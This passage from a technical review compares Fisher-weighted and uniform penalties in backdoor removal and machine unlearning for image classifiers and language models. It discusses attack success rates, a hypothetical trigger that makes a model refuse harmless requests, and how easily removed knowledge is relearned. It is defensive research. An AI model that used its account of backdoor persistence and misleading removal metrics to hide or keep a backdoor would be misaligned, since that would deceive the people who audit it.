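Without the penalty, the repair lowers benign accuracy by 5.0 points. The penalty reduces this loss by 2.7 points, with a range of 2.0 to 3.2 across all eight attacks, and the attack success rate barely changes. This is close to a matched-removal comparison, and it shows that staying near the anchor can protect the retained task without protecting the backdoor. But the ablation again compares the penalty only with no penalty, and doesn't include a uniform penalty, which also keeps the model near the anchor.

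The gain may be larger than in the one-layer method because the flatness term pushes weights throughout the network away from the anchor, so a penalty that pulls them back has more damage to prevent. Removing the flatness term raises the attack success rate by 3.1 points and benign accuracy by 0.4, which is consistent with this explanation.

The two Fisher terms could also work against each other. If the backdoor makes the loss on clean images sharper, some weights will have a high clean-data score because of the backdoor. The penalty would then discourage changes to those weights, while the flatness term would encourage them. The conflict seems small in practice, since removing the penalty lowers the attack success rate by only 0.1 points.

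### How far to trust the two ablations

The two papers do not independently confirm each other. For six attacks that appear in both ablations, the full methods have the same attack success rate to two decimal places, although one method changes the last layer and the other changes singular values throughout the network. The benign accuracies for these attacks differ by exactly 1, 1, 3, 0, 3 and 2 points. In the comparisons with rival methods, four accuracies for a CIFAR-10 model without a backdoor appear in the same order in both papers, but each belongs to a different rival in the second.

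The cause is unclear, but it could be an error in preparing the tables. Either way, the comparisons with rival methods are hard to use, and another group needs to confirm how much the penalty helps. The most useful replication would rerun the repair with no penalty, with the Fisher penalty and with a tuned uniform penalty, starting from the same backdoored models.

An explicit removal term would make such a test even cleaner. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) construct one from clean images. They start from the changes a trigger causes in neuron activations. Model owners usually can't measure these changes because they don't have the trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues argue that earlier methods of finding backdoor neurons from clean data agree poorly with the true values.

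Their substitute is the smallest change to the last layer's input that sends every clean image to a given class $k$. If $\hat x_i$ is that input for image $i$ and $v_k$ contains the last-layer weights for class $k$, they find

$$\min_s \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (v_k - v_j)\cdot(\hat x_i + s) \ge 0$$

for every image $i$ and every other class $j$. A backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach, so the class with an exceptionally small $s$ is the suspect. They then add this change to the inputs of the last layer and fine-tune the model to give the correct labels anyway.

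This puts the owner in a similar position to someone who has triggered images. The gradient of the new term could be used to estimate $g_i$, the rate at which moving a weight weakens the backdoor. An owner could then compare penalties at several levels of removal without relying on the optimiser or the learning rate to disturb the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues report better removal with high benign accuracy on three image datasets, but they tested a different removal term, not a different weighting of the penalty.

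### Dampening when only part of the poison is known

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied the case where a model's owner has found only some of the poisoned training images. Most of the methods they tested needed the owner to identify most of the poison. This was true even of retraining from scratch without the identified images, because the model relearns the backdoor from the poisoned images that remain. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks weights whose Fisher information is high on the forget data relative to the full training data, had some success when only a small part of the poison was identified.

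This is because finding more of the poison makes the estimate of the ratio less noisy but doesn't change it on average. Suppose 1 per cent of the training images contain the trigger, and the owner has found a tenth of them. A weight with a squared gradient of 1 on triggered images and 0 on all others has a Fisher value of 1 on the identified images and 0.01 on the full training set, so the ratio is 100. Neither value would change if the owner had found every triggered image.

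An importance-weighted penalty is much less suited to this case. The owner would compute the importance scores on the supposedly clean remainder, which still contains most of the triggered images, so the penalty would protect the backdoor's weight. Fine-tuning on the same images would also keep reinforcing the backdoor. The owner could avoid both problems with even a small set of images known to be clean, which the methods of Karim and colleagues assume is available.

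Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved dampening for this setting in *Potion*. They made the selection of weights less sensitive to extreme importance values and added a search for suitable settings. In tests with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a larger network on CIFAR-100, their method removed an average of 93.7 per cent of the poison's effect, compared with 83.4 per cent for the original dampening and 40.7 per cent for retraining without the identified images. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.7 points with the original dampening to 1.4, so the new version improved the trade-off between removal and accuracy. These results support using a ratio to select which weights to shrink, as does the quadratic model, but they don't test a distance penalty because dampening has none.

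### Concepts in image generators

Removing a concept from an image generator raises the same question about which part of a method protects the retained task. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) replaces one concept with another, so that a prompt naming a particular actor, for example, produces a generic middle-aged man. Training the model towards a substitute avoids the instability of gradient ascent. The method protects other concepts with an EWC penalty and with replay, which is continued training on images that the original model generated for other prompts.

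Replay is a form of retain term. In the quadratic model, a penalty with exact Fisher values pulls on the weights in the same proportions as a retain term, so adding the penalty to replay does not change the damage for the same amount of removal. The penalty can help only where replay falls short, for instance when the replayed images cover too few concepts and the Fisher values come from a wider set.

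Outside the quadratic model, replay has the usual advantages of a retain term over a diagonal penalty. It remains accurate after large changes and lets one weight compensate for another. The owner of a generator can also use it to make as many replay images as time allows, whereas the owner of a classifier has to find images elsewhere. Replay is therefore probably the main reason that image quality is preserved.

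The closest measured comparison of replay and the Fisher penalty is in REFIT, which tested a form of replay on a classifier. The original model labels extra images, and fine-tuning continues on them. When labelled images were scarce, this preserved more accuracy than the Fisher penalty, though not at strictly matched levels of removal. A direct test on generators would drop replay and the penalty one at a time, at the same level of removal, and would also try a uniform penalty with replay.

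### One trained model or many

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A random seed fixes these choices. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, examined how much the training seed affects the result of removing a class. They trained ResNet-18 networks with 75 seeds and ran each removal method ten times on every network, for five classes in each of their CIFAR tests.

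Suppose a study uses $I$ trained models and runs the removal $J$ times on each. The variance of its average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{removal}}}{J}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between trained models and $\sigma^2_{\text{removal}}$ the variance between repeated removals on the same model. Increasing $J$ reduces only the second part. For accuracy on the retain data after the original version of Selective Synaptic Dampening, the two variances averaged 120 and 40. One trained model with ten removals would then give a standard deviation of about 11 points. Ten models with one removal each would give 4 points, from the same number of removals.

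Dampening should give the same result every time on the same model, so its variance between removals should have been zero. It wasn't, and Lanyon and colleagues traced the variation to a fault in the published code that also biased the importance scores. Correcting the fault removed the variance between removals, but the variance between trained models was still 93, a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. Three methods that fine-tune the network had standard deviations of only about 0.2 points between models.

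These are averages over classes, and the variation was concentrated in some of them. That fits Foster and colleagues' finding that their dampening settings worked well for several classes but badly damaged the network when used to remove the "baby" class. With a single trained model, we can't tell whether the class or that particular network caused the damage. Studies that used the published code may also have the fault.

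Removal varied even more between trained models. With the corrected code, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points. The same threshold and shrinkage can therefore remove a class from one network and leave much of it in another. A matched-removal comparison of dampening needs separate tuning for each model, or enough models to average over the differences. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that the corrected method would need 358 training seeds on average to give a 95 per cent confidence interval 2 points wide on retain accuracy, while a method that fine-tunes on random labels would need only one.

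The penalty ablations look less fragile by this standard. Each attack requires its own backdoored model, so the later study's eight attacks gave eight trained models, and all of them showed a gain. Both versions of a repair also start from the same model, which cancels much of the variation between models. A gain of 2.7 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the 0.7-point gain in the earlier study, because repairs with only 500 images may vary more than the fine-tuning methods that Lanyon and colleagues tested. More seeds would not make up for the lack of a comparison with a uniform penalty, which affects every model in the same way. Alam and colleagues did compare their ratio-weighted penalty with a uniform one, but they did not tune the two separately or match their benign accuracy.

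The table summarises the classifier experiments. The REFIT results are for 20 per cent of the labelled images. The table gives benign accuracy before the repair, after a repair without the penalty and after a repair with it.

| Method | Model and data | What removes the behaviour | Source of the weights | Targeted behaviour before and after (%) | Benign accuracy (%) | Tuned uniform penalty at equal removal? |
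|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFIT, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | High learning rate | Fisher on the fine-tuning images | 100 / at most 20 (58 for distorted images) | 93.4 / 92.0 / 92.5 | No |
| REFIT, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | High learning rate | Fisher on the fine-tuning images | 100 / at most 10 (58 for distorted images) | 73.8 / 69.4 / 71.0 | No |
| REFIT, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet32 | High learning rate | Fisher on the fine-tuning images | 100 / at most 3 (58 for distorted images) | 59.6 / 53.6 / 55.2 | No |
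| Natural Gradient Fine-tuning, Karim and colleagues | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10, seven attacks | Natural gradient descent on the last layer | Fisher on 500 clean images | 99.0 / 4.5 | 91.5 / 86.9 / 87.6 | Not in the ablation |
| Fisher Information guided Purification, Karim and colleagues | PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10, eight attacks | Fine-tuning of singular values with a flatness term | Fisher on clean images | 99.7 / 1.5 | 91.9 / 86.9 / 89.6 | Not in the ablation |
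| Potion, Schoepf and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, and WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Shrinking selected weights | Ratio of two Fisher values | 93.7 per cent of the poison's effect removed | Average loss of 1.4 points | The method has no penalty |

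## Evidence from language models

The classifier experiments lacked a comparison with uniform weighting. Research on language models has begun to provide one, mainly through several controls that Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran in *FIRM*.

Removal from a language model usually targets a body of knowledge or the response to a trigger phrase. WMDP, a common test, consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. To measure what the model keeps, researchers use general tests instead of benign accuracy. The most common is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent on either test, so an ideal removal would lower the WMDP score to 25 per cent and leave the MMLU score unchanged. This may not be fully possible, because MMLU includes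 questions on subjects like virology and computer security.

Many of these methods also use LoRA, whose low-rank adapters add a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. The product $BA$ is the movement from the anchor, but its entries can't move independently. At rank 1, for example, an adapter that moves the weights in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 must also move those in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1. A penalty can therefore favour a pattern of movement that the adapter can't produce. FIRM avoids this by multiplying out $BA$ after training and adjusting each entry separately.

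### Merging updates with Fisher weights

Shah and colleagues study removal in federated learning, the same setting as the green-car attack. Each participant, or client, trains an adapter on its own data, then sends the weight changes and the diagonal empirical Fisher on that data to a central server. In the main experiment, six forget clients hold the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, and one retain client holds 600 MMLU questions. The model is Zephyr-7B.

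The server averages the changes and Fisher values from clients with the same subject. In each weight matrix, it divides the Fisher values by the largest one and sets all but the top 10 per cent to zero. The merged change to weight $j$ is then

$$\Delta_j = \gamma\left(\frac{\sum_i F_{f_i,j}\,\Delta_{f_i,j}}{\sum_i F_{f_i,j}} + \frac{\sum_k F_{r_k,j}\,\Delta_{r_k,j}}{\sum_k F_{r_k,j}}\right)$$

where $i$ runs over the forget subjects, $k$ runs over the retain clients, and $\gamma$ scales the whole update. (The formula here leaves out a small constant in each denominator.) Suppose biology has a Fisher value of 0.5 for some weight and a change of +0.02, while cybersecurity has a Fisher value of 0.1 and a change of −0.04. The weighted average is +0.01, whereas a plain average would be −0.01.

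With only one retain client, however, the Fisher value appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. It also cancels in the forget term wherever only one of the two subjects has a value in the top 10 per cent. In this experiment, the Fisher values therefore mostly determine which weights change, and have much less influence on how far they change.

### Three comparisons with uniform weights

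The study's three comparisons between Fisher and uniform weights gave very different results. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the uniform version first.

| Comparison | Same edited weights? | Size of the update | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | No | Same $\gamma$, different size | 24.8 / 42.4 | 24.5 / 48.3 |
| Scale-tuned averaging | No | Tuned separately | 45.8 / 45.6 | 48.6 / 51.3 |
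| Matched weights and size | Yes | Equal | 43.0 / 43.0 | 49.9 / 49.8 |

In the first comparison, both versions use $\gamma = 1$. After the uniform update, the model does no better than guessing on any of the tests. But the uniform version also changes every weight in the adapted matrices, so the same $\gamma$ produces a much larger update. Using the full Fisher diagonal, without the 10 per cent limit, gives exactly the same three test scores as uniform weights, probably because both models have collapsed into giving nearly the same answer to every question. A fixed scale can also mislead by making the update too small. When Shah and colleagues removed the denominators from the Fisher-weighted merge, the update became so small that it barely changed the model's scores.

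The second comparison tunes $\gamma$ separately for each version and pairs settings that forget about equally well. At a $\gamma$ of 0.30, the uniform average forgets about as much as FIRM does at 1.0, and FIRM's lead on MMLU falls from 23.8 points to 2.8. Most of the apparent advantage of Fisher weighting was therefore a difference in scale. The remaining lead is generally larger when the model forgets more, rising from zero at the weakest matched setting to 0.4 points at a somewhat stronger one and about 2.5 to 2.8 points at the two strongest. FIRM still edits fewer weights, which could explain this lead.

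The third comparison removes this difference. Both versions change the same weights, selected by the Fisher, and Shah and colleagues rescale the uniform update to the same overall size as the Fisher-weighted one. MMLU differs by 0.2 points in favour of uniform weights, and neither version is consistently better across ten values of $\gamma$. Shah and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't show a consistent advantage for the continuous Fisher weights. We would expect this, since those weights mostly cancel.

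The selection of weights is therefore the most likely source of the 2.8-point lead. It resembles the SalUn mask because it keeps the changes to the weights that matter most to each forget subject. The study has no control that selects the same number of weights at random.

The same caution about scale applies to the comparison with FULM, the closest earlier method. FULM adds the updates for different subjects instead of averaging them, and Shah and colleagues call the resulting growth "magnitude explosion". At similar levels of forgetting, FIRM scores 48.3 per cent on MMLU and FULM scores 45.9 per cent. Averaging a fixed set of updates is the same as adding them and dividing by their number, so averaging alone can't improve on a sum with a well-tuned scale. Averaging mainly makes the scale easier to choose when the number of subjects changes.

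Restricting the edited weights may also limit how much FIRM can remove. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 96.7 per cent before removal. FIRM reduced it only to 70.0 per cent, even at $\gamma = 16$, while FULM reduced it to 43.7 per cent with considerable loss elsewhere. FIRM may also remove less because it computes the Fisher on the original Zephyr model, which has not yet learned about the invented authors, so the scores can't reflect where training later stored those facts.

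### A weighted penalty and a tuned uniform one

FIRM's second step is much closer to the penalties discussed so far. It limits the estimated damage to each retain client's task, $\tfrac12\sum_j F_{r_k,j}\Delta_j^2$, and looks for the update within that limit that is closest to the merged one. The solution is

$$\Delta_j^* = \frac{\Delta_j}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k F_{r_k,j}}$$

where the server raises $\lambda_k$ until the damage estimate for client $k$ is within its limit. With one retain client and $\lambda = 9$, a weight with the maximum Fisher value of 1 keeps a tenth of its change, and one with a value of 0.01 keeps 92 per cent. Weights outside the top 10 per cent keep all of it.

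Shah and colleagues call this step a projection, but the same formula minimises

$$\tfrac12\sum_j(\Delta_j^*-\Delta_j)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_{r,j}(\Delta_j^*)^2$$

for one retain client. The second term is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, applied after training instead of during it. If every Fisher value were 1, each change would shrink by the same factor, $1/(1+\lambda)$. That is the same as choosing a smaller $\gamma$. So a comparison between the projected merge and an unprojected one with its own $\gamma$ is a comparison between an importance-weighted penalty and a tuned uniform one.

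The tuning matters because tightening the limit at a fixed $\gamma$ can also make the model forget much less. With $\gamma = 1$, a tighter limit raised MMLU from 48.2 to 53.5 per cent, but it also raised the biology score from 43.0 to 55.1 per cent. Lowering $\gamma$ without any projection does nearly as well. In the main series of runs, the unprojected merge scored 53.1 per cent on MMLU and 54.1 per cent on biology.

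Shah and colleagues therefore paired runs whose scores on biology and cybersecurity differed by at most half a point, without looking at their MMLU scores. They highlight two pairs in which the projection gains 0.7 and 1.7 points. All seven pairs in which the projection changed the update are listed below.

| $\gamma$ with projection | $\gamma$ without projection | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|
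| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | +0.67 |
| 2.2 | 1.5 | +1.72 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | +0.24 |

The losses are tiny and occur where the update is small, while the gains come with stronger removal, where there is more damage to prevent. Tightening the limit further added 0.2 to 1.5 points in three matched pairs and subtracted 0.9 in a fourth. This pattern is encouraging for weighting, but the gains are small enough for measurement error to matter. The biology test has 1,273 questions, so a score near 43 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, although using the same questions for both models reduces the error in their difference. In the main series, each extra point of forgetting on biology lowered the MMLU score by 0.4 to 0.9 points at around this level, so a one-point error in matching the removal could produce or hide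 a gain of 0.7.

The projection also sets a separate limit for each of the three weight matrices that the adapters change, while lowering $\gamma$ shrinks all three equally, so some of the gain may come from a better balance between the matrices. Giving each matrix its own uniform penalty would separate the effect of this balance from the effect of weighting within a matrix.

The study does not repeat training with different random seeds for any of its comparisons. Lanyon and colleagues found that variation between trained models also affects removal from language models. They point out that repeating the experiment needn't take long, since training a one-billion-weight model on TOFU took them about ten minutes. Training one FIRM adapter took under a minute, so a study with many seeds would be easy to run.

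Shah and colleagues tested forgetting on the same WMDP questions that the forget clients trained on, and the retain client trained on MMLU questions. A low WMDP score could therefore mean that the model has lost the underlying knowledge, or only that it now mishandles those questions. Testing the model on new questions about the same facts would help distinguish the two.

A diagonal penalty also misses interactions between weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) avoids scoring single weights by penalising changes in the model's internal representations of retained text. The method inserts a small matrix $U$, initially the identity, after certain layers, so the model starts out unchanged. The penalty is based on $\lVert \Delta U X\rVert^2$, where $\Delta U$ is the change in $U$ and the columns of $X$ are the inputs to $U$ on retained text. In the wheel-and-window example, raising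 one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the output on ordinary cars, so this penalty would allow it. But the penalty controls only the output of each inserted matrix, and treats all changes of the same size in that output as equally harmful.

### Starting an adapter from relative Fisher information

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use a ratio of sensitivities to set an adapter's initial weights. LoRA normally sets $B$ to zero and fills $A$ with random numbers. Cha and colleagues instead divide each weight's Fisher value on the forget data by its value on the retain data, and use this ratio, the relative Fisher, to find the part of $W$ that matters most to the forget data. They move that part into the adapter and subtract it from $W$, so the model's outputs don't change until training begins.

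They multiply each row of $W$ by the square root of the sum of its ratios, find the best low-rank approximation of the result, and undo the multiplication. They use one score per row because scoring each entry separately would require a slow iterative search. Summing the ratios makes a row's score sensitive to a single extreme ratio. If a row has 1,000 weights with ratios of 1, its sum is 1,000. If one of those weights instead has a ratio of 10,000 because its retain Fisher is close to zero, the sum is 10,999.

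They tested this initialisation, FILA, on three GPT-Neo models, which had to forget 32 passages that they could reproduce from their training data. Training stopped when a model reproduced those passages no better than text it had never seen, or after 20 epochs (passes through the data). One removal loss was gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data. The other replaced ascent with an inverted hinge loss,

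$$1 + p(\text{unwanted token}) - p(\text{most likely other token})$$

which can't grow without limit. Each cell below gives the result with the usual random start, then with FILA. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Before removal it was 17.8, 11.5 and 10.4 for the three models, from smallest to largest.

| Loss | Model size | Epochs | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
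|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 125 million | 8.6 / 7.4 | 40.8 / 42.0 | 129.4 / 89.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.3 billion | 19.3 / 7.8 | 45.0 / 44.2 | 31.8 / 54.5 |
| Gradient difference | 2.7 billion | 14.0 / 6.8 | 45.9 / 44.8 | 61.1 / 68.7 |
| Inverted hinge | 125 million | 11.4 / 6.0 | 41.9 / 42.2 | 32.9 / 24.0 |
| Inverted hinge | 1.3 billion | 20.0 / 13.0 | 47.1 / 48.3 | 14.9 / 14.7 |
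| Inverted hinge | 2.7 billion | 17.8 / 10.3 | 49.6 / 49.6 | 22.2 / 16.0 |

FILA speeds up removal in all six cases. It improves retention with the hinge loss but worsens it with gradient difference on the two larger models. Cha and colleagues explain that FILA also speeds up the divergence that gradient ascent causes. On TOFU, FILA sometimes pushed a model past the best point, and further training made the forgetting worse.

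The ratio may not explain the speed. With the usual random start, $B$ is zero, so $A$ receives no gradient at the first step and the adapter changes slowly. Any start that puts a substantial part of $W$ into the adapter avoids this. The earlier method PiSSA does so with the ordinary low-rank approximation of $W$, which FILA also uses when every ratio is 1. PiSSA would therefore be the natural uniform control, but the main experiments compare FILA only with the random start. *MAAT* (2026), which proposes another adapter method, describes this work as the closest existing example of using the Fisher to guide unlearning with adapters.

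Restricting the change to a low-rank adapter also didn't protect the models by itself. With the hinge loss, training all the weights gave perplexities of 18.1, 11.0 and 10.7, better than both adapter versions at every model size.

### Choosing which weights to train

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score each weight to decide whether unlearning may change it. They ask how the forget loss would respond to a small rescaling of one weight if the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss at its minimum. Their approximate answer is

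$$S_i = w_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

where $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses. Here $\gamma$ stands for the curvature of the retain loss, which they assume to be the same for every weight. In the quadratic model, differences in this curvature are the whole reason for weighting, so the derivation leaves out the very information an importance-weighted penalty depends on.

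The value of $\gamma$ also changes what the score measures. For TOFU and WMDP it is 0.000001, which multiplies the second term by a million. For a weight of 0.01 with a retain gradient of 0.00001, the second term is then 1,000 times as large as the first. The score is highest where both gradients are large, so it picks out shared weights, whereas a ratio picks out weights that only the targeted behaviour needs. For removing the Harry Potter books, $\gamma$ is 10,000, and the retain gradient hardly affects the score.

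Jia and colleagues find that the mask works best when it leaves 80 to 95 per cent of the weights free, so in practice it is much less selective than one would expect from the formula and mainly freezes the weights with the lowest scores. The table shows their results on TOFU with Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights. Each cell gives the average scores for forgetting and then for the retained tasks, both out of 100. Preference optimisation trains the model to decline the questions, and negative preference optimisation is Zhang and colleagues' bounded alternative to gradient ascent.

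| Removal loss | All weights | Random selection | WAGLE selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 51.6 / 81.2 | 49.5 / 80.9 | 53.5 / 81.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 95.8 / 56.2 | 95.5 / 42.3 | 96.0 / 61.9 |
| Preference optimisation | 72.3 / 88.9 | 71.9 / 87.7 | 74.2 / 89.4 |

WAGLE scores better than both alternatives on forgetting and retention with all three losses, so it doesn't improve one by worsening the other. The comparison with random selection also shows that freezing an arbitrary set of weights isn't enough. These results are stronger evidence for choosing weights carefully than those of any masked method discussed earlier.

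The size of the benefit is less clear. With negative preference optimisation, WAGLE raises the retention score by 5.7 points compared with training all the weights, but freezing randomly chosen weights lowers it by 13.9 points. Freezing a small random part of a large network probably wouldn't do so much harm in itself. The retention score may vary a lot between runs, and the table doesn't include the spread. The forgetting average also includes a measure that rewards treating forgotten and retained authors differently, so a model can do well on it by producing nonsense about the forgotten authors. Cha and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model with one that never saw those authors, which penalises excessive forgetting.

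On WMDP, the gains in MMLU are larger. With Zephyr-7B, MMLU after removal rises from 44.6 to 55.3 per cent for gradient difference and from 37.5 to 50.3 for negative preference optimisation, with slightly stronger forgetting in both cases. This experiment doesn't include random selection, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the scores.

Other research gives reason to doubt that finding the weights that store some knowledge helps to remove it. Jia and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing, a popular method for locating facts, doesn't reliably predict which layers are best to edit. According to *LACUNA* (2026), research published in 2025 showed that success in unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters selected by methods for locating memorised information.

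One explanation is that those methods find the wrong parameters. This is hard to check, because researchers normally don't know where a model stores anything. If they used one attribution method to define the right parameters, they would only learn whether other methods agree with it. *LACUNA* solves this by choosing, before training on the data, which individual parameters will store it.

Another possibility is that the methods correctly find the parameters that store the knowledge, but these aren't the best ones to change. A fact may depend on some weights that the retained task also needs and on others that it doesn't. The best mask balances how much changing a weight affects the targeted behaviour against how much it harms the retained task, whereas localisation methods concentrate on the effect on the targeted behaviour. Their failure is therefore evidence against masks based only on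 the forget data, but much weaker evidence against penalties based on the retained task's sensitivity, which can be set without knowing where the knowledge is stored.

### Does the removal last?

All the scores so far describe the model immediately after removal, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune it again on a little of the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports hundreds of small experiments on methods ranging from direct edits to blocking the updates during relearning. Nearly all produced a high loss on the forget data, but relearning typically restored the knowledge immediately.

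The quadratic model suggests that the choice of penalty does not affect how quickly the model relearns the removed behaviour. Removal lowers the model's preference for the unwanted answer by $c = \sum_i g_i d_i$. If relearning follows the gradient of that preference with learning rate $\eta$, each step raises the preference by $\eta\sum_i g_i^2$. With $g = (1, 1)$, $c = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, relearning takes five steps, whether removal moved the two weights by 0.5 each or by 0.01 and 0.99. Weighting the penalty by parameter reduces the damage to the retained task without making the removal harder to reverse. Lasting removal would have to change the gradients, and small movements near the anchor barely change them.

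MUDMAN tries to do this with meta-learning. It trains a copy of the model to recover the forgotten knowledge, and uses this adversary to work out how to change the main model. The proposed explanation is that ordinary unlearning only makes the relevant circuits dormant. A dormant circuit can't be located from gradients, but it is active again in the adversary, so it can be unlearned further. MUDMAN also normalises the unlearning gradients.

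The third component, disruption masking, protects the retained task by blocking updates to weights on which the forget and retain gradients differ in sign. It ignores the size of the gradients, but can still act as a rough form of importance weighting. Suppose removal has moved a weight up by 0.1, and the retained task pulls it back with a gradient of $0.1a_i$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $a_i$ is 100, the pull is 10 and the mask blocks nearly every further step up. If $a_i$ is 1, the pull is only 0.1, and noise reverses the gradient's sign often enough that the mask allows about 46 per cent of the steps. Weights that matter less to the retained task can therefore move further, without the owner computing a separate score for them.

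The experiments allow MMLU to fall by at most one percentage point during unlearning. This reverses the matched-removal comparison by holding the damage roughly fixed and measuring how well the removal lasts. Under this limit, MUDMAN does better than TAR, a leading earlier method. The result is for meta-learning, masking and normalisation combined, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the mask. A uniform penalty with the same MMLU limit would be a useful comparison for the mask.

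*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives location a larger role in lasting removal. Its hypothesis is that a model first looks up a fact in certain layers and then extracts the answer in others. Editing only the extraction would leave the fact inside the model, where an attacker might find another way to reach it, so editing the lookup should last longer. This fits the finding that location doesn't predict immediate success, because two edits can score equally well at first and still differ in how easily someone can reverse them.

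### When a low attack success rate is misleading

Even the immediate success of a repair is hard to measure for backdoors in language models, because a model can word the same response in many ways. Suppose a trigger phrase makes a model refuse harmless requests with the fixed sentence "I can't help". If the attack success rate counts only that exact sentence, a model that outputs "We can't help" after the repair counts as successfully repaired, even though the user still gets no answer. The attacker's target is easier to recognise in an image classifier, which has a fixed list of labels.

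Recovery accuracy, which Dunnett and colleagues report for image classifiers, points to a better measure. Give the model the same requests with and without the trigger, and grade whether each answer is good. The share of the backdoor's effect that remains is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

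In an invented example, a model without a backdoor would answer 70 per cent of the requests well. After the repair, the fixed refusal appears in only 5 per cent of triggered answers, which is the attack success rate, but only 28 per cent are good, so 60 per cent of the harm remains. The other answers may be different refusals or nonsense caused by the repair, and the grader should record which, because they need different remedies.

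Relying on attack success rate can make comparisons of penalties misleading. If two methods both reach a rate of 5 per cent, one may have restored normal answers while the other has only changed the wording of the refusal. Matching them on that rate would treat them as equally successful, and tuning for it could select the wrong penalty strength.

Tests of knowledge have a similar weakness. A model that answers "A" to every WMDP question scores about 25 per cent, the same as one that has forgotten the material. In one FIRM experiment, a model was meant to forget the Harry Potter books, and its answers to 100 questions about them had no measured overlap with the correct answers. A model that had never read the books would probably still share an occasional word with the correct answers. Shah and colleagues warn that zero overlap doesn't prove complete removal.
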